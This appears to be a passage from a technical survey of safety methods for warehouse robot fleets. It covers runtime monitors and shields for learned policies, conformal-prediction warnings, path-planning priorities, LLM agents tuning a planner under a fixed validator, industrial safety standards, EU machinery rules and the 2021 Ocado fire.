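A rule of the form "whenever A happens, B eventually follows" is a liveness property. WiseML makes such rules checkable by requiring B in the next step. This works for "if the door is closed, open it", because an agent facing a door can always open it, but not for deliveries, which a warehouse robot cannot complete in one step.

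The group tested WiseML in random grid worlds with water on a quarter of the free cells. The agent had to switch on a light and pass through a door to reach its goal, and entering water ended the episode. For each grid size, the group generated 30 maps and trained the agent ten times on each map with monitors and ten times without:

| Grid | Runs that converged, with monitors | Runs that converged, without | Deaths per converged run, without |
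|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 96.3% | 78.0% | 4,484 |
| 9 by 9 | 91.3% | 47.7% | 8,302 |
| 11 by 11 | 80.7% | 33.0% | 5,970 |
| 13 by 13 | 55.3% | 9.0% | 2,664 |
| 15 by 15 | 66.0% | 2.0% | 3,053 |

The monitored agents never entered water, and they converged 39% to 55% faster on average than unmonitored agents. The speed comparison covers only runs that converged, and only 6 of the 300 unmonitored runs on the largest grid did. Part of the gain came from help with the task, because two of the five rules made the agent switch on the light and open the door, which it needed to do anyway.

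Mallozzi and colleagues assumed that the perception component made no mistakes. They used WiseML only during learning and left tests on trained agents to later work. They still argue that the monitors should stay on after training, and one of their examples supports this, since an unmonitored agent kept dying long after it had converged.

WiseML's rules would need more information to handle several agents. Each rule depends only on one agent's perceptions, state and proposed action. That is enough to avoid water, which does not move. But if two robots face each other across a free cell and both propose to enter it, each robot's monitor would approve the move because the cell is empty, and the robots would crash. A fleet version would have to collect every robot's proposal before approving any of them, as a central shield does. It would also need a rule to decide which robot to penalise when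 either could have prevented the conflict.

### Measuring how close a rule is to breaking

A monitor with only two verdicts gives the same one whether robots pass 2 metres or 2 centimetres apart. Signal temporal logic (STL), which applies to numerical measurements, also measures the margin by which a requirement is met or violated. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to predict violations.

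Every basic condition in STL has the form $h(x) \ge 0$. If two robots at positions $p_1$ and $p_2$ must stay at least 0.5 m apart, then

$$h(x) = \|p_1 - p_2\| - 0.5$$

The robustness score $\rho$ extends this margin to whole formulas. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, "eventually" takes the largest, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "not" reverses the sign. A run satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative.

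Suppose the robots must also get robot 1 to within 0.3 m of a workstation by second 4:

| Second | Distance between robots | Separation margin | Robot 1 to workstation | Arrival margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 m | 1.5 | 3.0 m | −2.7 |
| 1 | 1.4 m | 0.9 | 2.2 m | −1.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 m | 0.4 | 1.4 m | −1.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 m | 0.2 | 0.7 m | −0.4 |
| 4 | 1.1 m | 0.6 | 0.2 m | 0.1 |

The separation rule scores 0.2, its margin at second 3. The arrival rule scores 0.1, its margin at second 4. Together the rules score 0.1, the lower of the two scores, so the run narrowly satisfies both. For a whole fleet, the separation score is the smallest margin over all pairs of robots and all moments.

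### Turning past errors into a warning

At second 2, the values in the last two rows of the table have not yet been observed. A predictor, usually a neural network trained on earlier runs, can estimate them, and the monitor can calculate a score from the estimate. The monitor then needs a measure of how reliable that score is.

Zhao and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that bounds new errors using old ones. They take $K$ earlier runs that the predictor has not trained on, stop each at the same moment and let the predictor estimate the rest. For run $i$, the error is the predicted score minus the true one:

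$$R^{(i)} = \rho(\hat X^{(i)}) - \rho(X^{(i)})$$

A large positive error means that the predictor made the run look safer than it was. The method sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position $p$, which it calls $C$:

$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil, \qquad \Pr\left(\rho(X) \ge \rho(\hat X) - C\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The bound relies on the new run coming from the same distribution as the old ones. Its error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $K+1$ errors, so it falls within the first $p$ places with probability at least $p/(K+1)$.

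With 19 earlier runs and $\delta = 0.2$, $p$ is 16. Suppose the 16th smallest error is 0.15 m. If the predicted separation score is 0.2, the lower bound is 0.05, and the robots will keep their distance with probability at least 80%. If the predicted score is 0.1, the bound is −0.05 and the monitor gives a warning. The warning means that the monitor cannot rule out a violation at the chosen level of confidence, not that a violation is likely.

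This works with any policy, including a neural network that nobody can analyse, because it uses only recorded runs. But the 80% guarantee is an average over runs, so the bound could hold almost always in quiet aisles and fail often in crowded ones. The guarantee also covers only a single check at a fixed moment. If a monitor repeats the check every second, the chance that all the bounds hold may be below 80%.

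### When the floor differs from the simulator

The bound assumes that old and new runs come from the same distribution, which will be false if the old runs come from a simulator. Zhao and colleagues therefore assume a limit $\varepsilon$ on how much the two distributions differ. One of the measures they allow is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. With this measure, their correction simplifies to

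$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+\varepsilon) \rceil$$

In the example, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ raises $p$ from 16 to 18. If the 18th smallest error is 0.30 m, a predicted score of 0.2 now gives a bound of −0.10, and the monitor warns about a run it would have passed before.

No finite bound exists once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\delta$, so the method is unsuitable for certifying that accidents are very rare. To bound the chance of a violation at 1 in 1,000, an operator would need a difference between simulator and floor of less than 0.001 and, even with a perfect simulator, at least 999 earlier runs. In the group's tests with simulated drones, lowering the swarm's reference speed from 6 to 5.9 produced estimated differences of 0.077 to 0.217.

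The group estimated these values from 500 runs of the slower swarm. An operator opening a new warehouse has no such runs and would have to guess $\varepsilon$. If the guess is too low, the guarantee fails without any sign that it has.

### Tests with simulated drones

The tests used swarms of five, seven and ten drones flying among 14 obstacles. After 50 time steps, the monitor had to predict whether drone 1 would satisfy its rule up to step 120. The drone had to stay off the ground, keep clear of the obstacles and reach the goal area. It also had to stay in prompt contact with a drone flying low enough to communicate with an observer on the ground. The group stated this last condition in spatio-temporal reach and escape logic (STREL), an extension of STL that can describe distances through a communication network.

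The target was for the bound to hold in 80% of runs. In each of 50 repetitions, the group calculated the bound from 500 runs at the original speed and tested it on 100 runs at the lower speed. With five drones, the correction raised $p$ from 401 to 471. The uncorrected bound held in too few runs. For a simpler rule without the communication condition, the corrected bound typically held in more than 80% of test runs. The group's earlier paper, *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), also found that only the corrected bound reached the target.

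A single comparison of three predictors had a target coverage of 70%, meaning that the bound should hold in 70% of runs. Coverage in testing was 78% with a recurrent network, 69% with a convolutional network and 87% with a transformer. The transformer made the worst predictions, and its large errors produced a very cautious bound, which is easy to satisfy but gives many unnecessary warnings. High coverage alone therefore doesn't show that a monitor is good.

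A bound on the overall score also does not show which part of the rule is at risk. The group developed two versions that bound each condition separately for every drone and future step, so a warning can identify the condition and the time. In the same comparison, the bounds from both versions held in 100% of runs, which suggests they are more cautious than necessary.

Online calculation took about 0.05 seconds per run with five drones and 0.09 with ten, not counting prediction. The two more detailed versions took 0.19 and 7.8 seconds with ten drones. As the number of drones increases, these times grow far more slowly than a model checker's state space. However, a central computer has to receive every drone's position.

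The drones followed a fixed flocking algorithm rather than a learned policy, and the rules did not require them to keep a safe distance from one another. The method could handle learned policies and a separation rule, but these tests do not show how accurate its warnings would be for either.

### Enforcing deliveries as well as safety

A monitor that checks only the distance between robots will never warn that a fleet has stopped moving. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) presents shields that enforce liveness as well as safety. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot must not drop a parcel but must also deliver it eventually. The shields, called Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs), adjust the choices of a policy that has already been trained.

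An ordinary safety shield can list the forbidden actions in each state. Eventual delivery is harder to enforce this way, because any single detour is harmless and only endless detours break the rule. A strategy template solves this by sorting some actions into three groups:

- The robot must never take an unsafe action, such as driving into a wall.
- It may take a co-live action for a while but must eventually stop for good. An example is entering an aisle that the fleet has to vacate permanently.
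- A live group contains actions that make progress, such as turning towards a workstation. If the robot keeps coming to places where it could take one, it must keep taking one from time to time.

A program computes the template by solving a game on a graph of the possible transitions, and it doesn't need their probabilities. Any policy that follows the template satisfies the specification, provided the robot starts in a state from which the specification can be satisfied.

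The shield then changes the policy's action probabilities. If $\mu(a)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$, the shield first calculates

$$\mu''(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe} \\ \mu(a) - \gamma\, n_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live} \\ \mu(a) + \gamma\, n_H & \text{if } a \text{ is in live group } H \end{cases}$$

and leaves other actions unchanged. The count $n_a$ is how often the robot has taken the co-live action. The count $n_H$ is how often it has passed up the live group since last taking an action from it. The shield rescales the results into probabilities, removes any at or below a threshold $\theta$, and rescales again.

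The enforcement parameter $\gamma$ sets how quickly the pressure builds up. Suppose a loaded robot keeps passing a junction where it could turn towards a workstation, but its policy turns with a probability of only 10%. With $\theta = 0.05$, the shielded probability of turning is:

| Times passed without turning | $\gamma = 0.05$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 40% |
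| 5 | 28% | 74% |
| 20 | 55% | 92% |
| 34 | 67% | 100% |

With the higher setting, the probability of driving on falls to the threshold after 34 passes, and the shield removes that choice. With the lower setting, this takes 340 passes. An operator can change $\gamma$ while the robot is working. In a longer version of the paper, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) suggest raising $\gamma$ when a robot with a nearly empty battery has to reach a charging station.

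The timing guarantee is weak. The group proves that suitable settings can make a robot visit its goal states at least once every $|Q|$ steps on average, where $|Q|$ is the number of states in the model. For a model with 2.2 million states and one step per second, that is about once every 25 days. Robots can visit far more often than this, but a warehouse with delivery deadlines would need to include those deadlines in the specification.

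STARs can also adapt when an actuator, such as a steering motor, fails. If a robot can no longer turn left, the program marks every left turn as unsafe. This may create a conflict wherever a left turn was the only way to make progress, and the program must then revise the template. If the fault comes and goes, the shield leaves out the action only while it is unavailable. Anand and colleagues do not report a test of either response. In a fleet, a robot that breaks down also becomes an obstacle, so the other robots' graphs would have to change too. If it blocks the only route to a workstation, no shield can enforce deliveries there.

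In the first benchmark, the group trained one robot to earn rewards on a grid and then used STARs to make it also visit a separate goal area. Across 383 random grids, raising $\gamma$ increased visits and reduced reward. Reward fell more steeply when the two areas were far apart. Visits stayed low when the group instead added randomness to the policy.

A second benchmark used a simulated lunar lander, with a policy trained to land safely anywhere. The shield had to guide it to a randomly placed pad, and the group ran 200 trials of each version:

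| Shield | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The group computed this shield from a 60 by 60 grid that ignores the lander's speed and tilt, so the proof does not apply and 87% is only a measured result. Still, the result shows that a crude model can guide a trained policy most of the time.

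The only benchmark with several trained agents was Overcooked-AI, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The group used it to measure how long the shield takes to compute. The models had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, and computing the shield for the largest took about an hour. The paper does not report how the cooks behaved with the shield, so the benefit of STARs for a learned team is still unmeasured.

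### After the warning

A predictive monitor like that of Zhao and colleagues produces a bound, but someone still has to decide what the robots should do when that bound turns negative. WiseML can block the action, replace it or request another from the policy. Requesting another helps only if the policy can choose a different action in the same situation; otherwise it will choose the blocked action again.

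Stopping is the obvious replacement for an action the monitor rejects, and it usually works for one robot on an empty floor. In a fleet, one stop can force other robots to stop. Suppose three loaded robots drive up an aisle in line and a monitor stops the first. The second and third have to stop behind it, and if the third stops in a crossing, it blocks the other aisle too. None of them can escape under the shelves because they are loaded. The last robot has to back out before the others can, but its route may already be full.

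A monitor that works correctly can also leave two robots stuck when they meet head-on. If both stop 0.9 m apart, their separation margin stays at 0.4 and the safety rule is never broken. Only a rule that sets a deadline for deliveries would reveal the problem. A central program or a priority rule then has to choose one robot to back out and make sure it has somewhere to go.

False warnings disrupt work more as the fleet grows. With twenty robots, a monitor that checked each of the 190 pairs separately and gave a false warning in 1% of checks would produce about two false warnings every time it checked the fleet. Stopping a robot for each one would nearly halt work on the floor.

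Stops also change the behaviour that the monitor predicts. A policy trained among moving robots may react badly to a stopped robot, and uninterrupted runs give the predictor no examples of that reaction to learn from. The earlier runs used to calculate the bound should therefore include stops, made under the same rules as in the working fleet.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. A robot travelling at 1.5 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 1.125 m to stop, so if it is following 1 m behind another robot and the robot ahead halts almost at once, they will collide. At the wet crossing in the discussion of shields, an emergency stop could leave a robot in the one cell where the other robot might slide into it.

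## How working warehouses keep robot fleets safe

Warehouse operators must prevent collisions in fleets far larger than the teams in most of these experiments. Nobody appears to have reported a deployment that combines formal verification with MARL. Liu and Li's verified training and Adalat and colleagues' contract shields have run only in simulation. Companies rarely publish their control software, so such a system could exist without outsiders knowing.

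Working fleets generally rely on two separate safety layers. A central traffic program plans routes that do not conflict, and protective equipment on the robots or around the floor guards against whatever the program did not foresee. *Late Autumn* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators run one general planner at many sites because experts cannot tune it for each site. Amazon had hundreds of thousands of robots by 2025, and a central coordinator assigns the tasks on its floors, according to *DeepFleet* (Agaskar, Siva and colleagues, 2025).

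### Reserving cells and times

Multi-agent path finding (MAPF) is the problem of computing a path for every robot on a shared floor so that no two paths conflict. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which each robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits at each step, and no two robots may share a cell or swap cells. In the "lifelong" version, a robot that reaches its goal receives another, and the objective is to maximise throughput, the number of goals the fleet reaches in a given time.

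Finding the best set of paths takes too long for a large fleet, so planners use simpler methods. In prioritized planning, the planner chooses paths for the robots one at a time, in a fixed order. The first robot takes its shortest path, and the planner reserves each cell on that path for the step at which the robot will be there. Every later robot must take a path that avoids the existing reservations.

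Suppose an aisle has five cells, (1,1) to (5,1), with a side bay at (4,2) next to the fourth. Robot A has to drive from the left end to the right end, and robot B from right to left. If A plans first, the result is:

| Step | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,1) | (5,1) |
| 1 | (2,1) | (4,1) |
| 2 | (3,1) | (4,2) |
| 3 | (4,1) | (4,2) |
| 4 | (5,1) | (4,1) |
| 5 | (5,1) | (3,1) |
| 6 | (5,1) | (2,1) |
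| 7 | (5,1) | (1,1) |

B's shortest path would put it in cell (3,1) at step 2, but A has reserved that cell for that step. So B pulls into the bay, waits for A to pass and then drives on.

If B plans first, it reserves the whole aisle for steps 0 to 4. A cannot reach the bay before B comes through, so the planner finds no path for A, even though the table shows that both robots can reach their goals. Prioritized planning is incomplete in this sense, and its success depends on the order in which the robots plan.

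Any complete set of paths from such a planner obeys the collision rule, because the planner never accepts a move that conflicts with a reservation. This guarantee assumes that all robots move in step. If A runs one step late, it enters (4,1) at step 4, exactly when B comes out of the bay, and they crash. A controller can prevent this by letting B enter the cell only once A has actually left it, so a delay makes B wait instead of causing a collision. But this rule does not prevent deadlock.

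### Learning who goes first

Two robots have two possible orders, but 120 robots have about $7 \times 10^{198}$. Zheng, Ma and colleagues, a group from MIT and the warehouse-automation company Symbotic, trained a neural network to propose good ones. The network receives each robot's shortest path to its coming goals, ignoring the other robots, and puts the robots in order one by one. It can propose several orders at once. The planner tries each of them and scores it by

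$$\text{cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(e_i + \beta s_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of robots and $e_i$ is the length of robot $i$'s path. If the planner finds no path for a robot, it gives that robot its shortest path regardless of conflicts and sets $s_i$ to 1. The weight $\beta$, set to 100 in the tests, heavily penalizes such failures. The published formula has a minus sign in front, which is probably a misprint because it would make the planner choose the worst order. Without the minus sign, the planner chooses the order with the lowest value. It plans 20 steps ahead, lets the robots carry out the first five, and then plans again.

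Even the best-scoring order may leave some robots with conflicting paths. At each step, a repair program then checks the robots' planned moves in random order and makes robots wait if they would otherwise collide. This removes all conflicts within the 20 steps but does not guarantee progress, because robots in a loop may all stay where they are if each needs to move into the next one's cell. The group reports that such deadlocks were uncommon in its tests.

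A badly trained network can therefore slow the fleet down, but it cannot make two simulated robots collide. Unlike a shielded policy, the network never chooses a movement. Because one network sets the order for the whole fleet, this is reinforcement learning with a single decision-maker rather than MARL.

The reward decreases as the robots' average distance from their goals grows, and it includes a penalty of 1,000 for each robot that is stuck waiting or has no path. The group trained separate networks for 80, 100 and 120 robots on two simulated floors. One resembles an Amazon fulfilment centre, and the other a Symbotic warehouse, where obstacles take up 56.6% of the map and robots must pass through small cross-aisles. Training for 120 robots took about four days on one graphics processor.

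On average, throughput was 25% higher than with the same planner and random orders. Because both versions use the same planner and repair program, the learned order accounts for the difference. MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* describes the 25% as a gain over traditional algorithms as well as random search, but the paper gives that figure for the comparison with random orders. The paper also claims the highest total throughput among all the planners tested. All the tests were in simulation, and Symbotic paid for the research. MIT News describes the system as "still far away from real-world deployment".

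### Predicting traffic on Amazon's floors

Agaskar and colleagues trained Amazon's four DeepFleet models, which are neural networks, on records from the company's warehouses to predict what robots would do next. The models learn to imitate what the robots did under Amazon's existing control software and receive no reward for good traffic, so this is not reinforcement learning. In the published tests, the models did not control any robots.

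For the test, the group held back seven days of records from seven warehouse floors and had each network predict the following 60 seconds:

| Model | What it works from | Parameters | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | each robot's nearest neighbours | 97 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | each robot's history and the whole floor | 840 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
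| Image-floor | the floor as a picture, one pixel per cell | 900 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | the floor as a network of connected places | 13 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

The position error is the average distance between the predicted and actual paths after a program has aligned them in time as well as it can. The congestion error is the relative error in the predicted share of travel time that robots lose because they delay one another. If they actually lose 20% of their time, an error of 3.4% means a prediction between about 19.3% and 20.7%.

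The best model could thus be useful for forecasting traffic jams, but an average error of almost 9 metres is much too large for predicting whether two particular robots will collide. During the predictions, the simulated robots stay apart because each must reserve the cells it needs to drive through and wait if another robot has already reserved them. Amazon's own controllers kept the robots apart on the real warehouse floors that supplied the data.

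Agaskar and colleagues name congestion forecasting and adaptive routing as intended uses but report no test in which the models changed how robots drove. When Amazon announced DeepFleet in July 2025, it said the system would improve its fleet's travel time by 10%. The paper contains no experiment that would support or contradict that figure.

### Learning who does which job

A learned policy can also assign fetching tasks to robots while a separate controller handles the driving. In *Together We Rise*, Pal, Chauhan and Baranwal (2025) train two networks alternately. One picks the next task from a queue of five, and the other picks the robot, sometimes choosing a busy robot that will soon be free nearby over an idle one far away.

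A conventional controller then steers each robot towards its target and adds a repulsive force between robots that come close. The force comes from a potential

$$U = \begin{cases} \dfrac{k}{2}\left(\dfrac{1}{d} - \dfrac{1}{d_{\min}}\right)^2 & \text{if } d < d_{\min} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the distance between two robots, $d_{\min}$ is the minimum allowed distance and $k$ sets the strength. As the formula stands, there is no force until the robots are already closer than the minimum, and just below it the force is still weak. A designer would have to set $d_{\min}$ well above the distance that really matters. Two robots that meet head-on in an aisle could also come to rest where the pull towards their goals balances the push away from each other.

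The group gives no safety proof or collision counts. It measures performance with a score that combines the distance to each task with the delay before a robot starts it, where lower is better. The baseline tries every pairing of a queued task with a robot and picks the pairing that would finish soonest. With 10 simulated robots and evenly spread orders, the learned system's score was about 13% lower than the baseline's, averaged over five test sets. When orders came in a rush, it was about 3% lower with either 10 or 30 robots. Robots load and unload instantly in these tests, and the system cannot reassign a task if a robot breaks down.

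Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022) use MARL in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*. The group includes researchers at Dematic, which builds warehouse systems. In their main warehouse, human pickers walk to the shelves and place items on robotic vehicles, which collect whole orders and take them to a delivery point. A manager network assigns each worker, human or robot, to a zone. Each worker's own policy then chooses a location in that zone, and the standard A* algorithm finds the shortest path there.

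The group tested this in Dematic's simulator and in a modified version of RWARE in which robots also do the picking:

| Simulated warehouse | Vehicles and pickers | Best conventional rule | Best learned method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dematic, large | 16 and 8 | 1,230 | 1,371 | 11% |
| Dematic, two halves joined by a passage | 16 and 4 | 677 | 804 | 19% |
| Modified RWARE, large | 14 and 7 | 67 | 86 | 28% |

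The figures are picks per hour from the last 50 training episodes. Each pick is an order line, which is one product and the quantity required.

The study does not measure safety, although people share the floor with the robots. The policies are rewarded for picks and deliveries and penalized slightly for time, but not penalized for near misses. Learning affects traffic only indirectly. In the modified RWARE, robots that all used the same policy lost time to frequent collisions or deadlocks, and the manager reduced this by spreading them over the floor. Simulated pickers also always go where their policy sends them. A real picker may turn back for a dropped glove, and the vehicles would need another way to avoid that person.

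### Language models that rewrite the planner

Tang and colleagues moved the learning even further from the robots by using coding agents, in which a large language model writes and tests software, to adapt a 9,000-line planner to one site. They simulated 100 robots on a floor modeled on an existing automated warehouse, with 691 free cells, 470 of them in corridors one cell wide. In each of six campaigns, an agent submitted 100 versions of the planner. The agent could study some test cases in detail, but the official score came from cases it never saw.

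The original planner completed 1.23 tasks per step. The campaigns raised this by between 22% and 60%, to 1.97 at best, and the gains held when the group tested the final versions on 20 new cases.

Several of the improvements address head-on meetings in aisles. Three agents independently discovered that robots were blocking one another at corridor entrances. The agents gave priority to robots leaving a corridor, so that robots entering it back off instead of pushing them deeper. In one campaign, adding this rule in a change of about 45 lines raised throughput from 1.24 to 1.38. The improvements mostly carried over to another layout and to a fleet of 150 robots. They largely disappeared when 80% of the tasks were outgoing deliveries, and two of the six planners then did 6% worse than the original.

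Before the robots carry out a joint move, a validator in the simulator checks whether any of them would share or swap cells. The agents could change the planner's logic but not the validator, and the group confirmed that none of the 102 improving versions had changed it. A bad change to the planner, whether written by a person or an agent, could therefore reduce throughput but not cause a collision in an executed plan.

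The validator does not check whether a plan arrives on time. One version of the planner could search for up to 0.88 seconds and then start its main search with a new one-second limit, although the whole call was supposed to take at most one second. A code review revealed this problem, which was not visible in the score. On a real warehouse floor, robots might run out of instructions while waiting for a late plan. The group intends to test reviewed versions on physical robots but has not yet done so.

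The five systems divide the work between learning and collision avoidance as follows:

| System | Largest fleet tested | What learning affects | What keeps the robots apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, Ma and colleagues | 120 | the order of planning | reservations and a repair program |
| DeepFleet | recorded traffic from seven floors | predictions only | reservations in simulation, Amazon's controllers on the floor |
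| Pal and colleagues | 30 | tasks and choice of robot | repulsive forces |
| Krnjaic and colleagues | 16 vehicles, 8 pickers | destinations | a separate navigation controller, not assessed for safety |
| Tang and colleagues | 150 | the planner's code | a validator for every move |

None of the five tests put a learned system in charge of physical robots. In the two strongest designs, the learned part affects the robots' movements only through reservations or a validator, so designers can rule out conflicts in the plan without proving anything about a neural network. This may be one reason verified MARL has not reached large fleets. The separation limits robots to learning traffic habits that the planner can carry out, and it leaves deadlock unsolved.

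### Scanners, speed limits and emergency stops

A planner can reserve cells only for the robots it controls, so a fallen box or a person who steps into an aisle has no reservation. Protective equipment handles these cases without using the fleet's plans.

The main international standard is ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks and was published in its second edition in 2023. Where people may be present, a truck needs a detection system that stops it before it hits someone. Most trucks use a laser scanner that monitors a protective field in front of them. The standard specifies tests with simple stand-ins for parts of a person, including an upright cylinder 70 mm wide and 400 mm tall, roughly the size of a lower leg.

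The protective field has to be at least as long as the truck's stopping distance:

$$s = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t_r$ is the delay before the brakes take hold, and $a$ is the braking rate. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², a truck moving at 1.5 m/s needs 1.575 m to stop. At 0.3 m/s it needs only 0.135 m. Many trucks therefore switch to a shorter detection field when they slow down, so they can approach a shelf or workstation without triggering a stop. The standard limits trucks to 0.3 m/s in some situations where they have to move with detection switched off.

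This equipment protects people better than it protects robots from each other. Suppose two such trucks drive head-on at 1.5 m/s, each with a scanner field of 1.575 m. Both scanners react when the gap is 1.575 m, but together the trucks need 3.15 m to stop. They collide with each still moving at about 1.25 m/s. The planner has to prevent this unless the operator lengthens the fields or lowers the speed.

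Trucks also have emergency stop buttons, and a person has to reset the truck before it can drive again. In some areas, the standard allows trucks to run without detecting people, provided the zone is closed and only authorised people may enter. A fence then protects people instead of a scanner, and the gates have to bring the trucks to a safe state before anyone goes in.

Engineers express the reliability of such functions as a performance level. Detection of people must reach level d, or fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the scanner unable to stop the truck, whether or not anyone is in the way. A fleet of 100 trucks running around the clock accumulates 876,000 hours a year, so it should average fewer than 0.88 such failures a year. Engineers calculate the failure rate from the quality of the components, duplicate circuits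 and self-tests. No comparable method exists for a learned driving policy, and the test runs in MARL experiments are far too short to demonstrate a rate that low.

### When the safety component itself has learned

In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the original text). An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, carry devices that detect people and other obstacles, or do both.

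The regulation's treatment of machine learning depends on whether the learned part performs a safety function. Safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" are among the products that need the strictest assessment, as are systems of this kind built into a machine. Manufacturers can declare for themselves that most machines comply, but for these products they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the purpose.

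Under these rules, a network that only proposes priorities, as in the MIT study, would not be on that list if the scanners and brakes work independently of the network. A learned policy that replaced the scanner's stop function could be on it. "Self-evolving" clearly covers a system that keeps learning on the warehouse floor, but it is debatable whether the term covers a network that stopped changing after training.

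A shield computed from a formal model involves no machine learning, so it would avoid the special category. But if the manufacturer relied on it to protect people, it would still be safety software and have to meet the general requirements. Manufacturers have an incentive to keep both learned policies and shields in the traffic layer, where a failure reduces throughput, and to leave protecting people to equipment that assessors already understand.

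The regulation also requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct the machine at any time. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the behaviour develops in foreseeable ways. For software that performs safety functions, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. An execution monitor could supply part of that record.

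### The fire at Erith

Measures that protect people do not necessarily protect the warehouse. On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and about 100 firefighters attended. Ocado said that three robots had collided. The robots there drive on top of a large grid and lift grocery boxes from the stacks below. People do not normally work on the grid, so avoiding collisions there depends almost entirely on controlling the robots.

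According to the company, the damage affected less than 1% of the grid. But the warehouse, which had been handling about 150,000 orders a week, had to stop operating. Ocado's retail business later estimated the lost sales at about £35 million.

In its statements at the time, Ocado did not explain why the robots collided. A planner that reserves cells and times would not have assigned three robots to the same cell at once, but robots can still collide if one is not where the controller has recorded it, fails to brake or loses its connection.

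The fire also shows a weakness in counting collisions. The constrained training described earlier typically counts every collision equally, so a scrape that delays two robots by a few seconds matters as much as a collision that sets a warehouse on fire. A fleet could meet a limit on its average number of collisions and still run an unacceptable risk of a very expensive one. To reflect that risk, a designer would have to weight collisions by speed, battery damage and location, and would have very few real accidents from which to estimate the weights.
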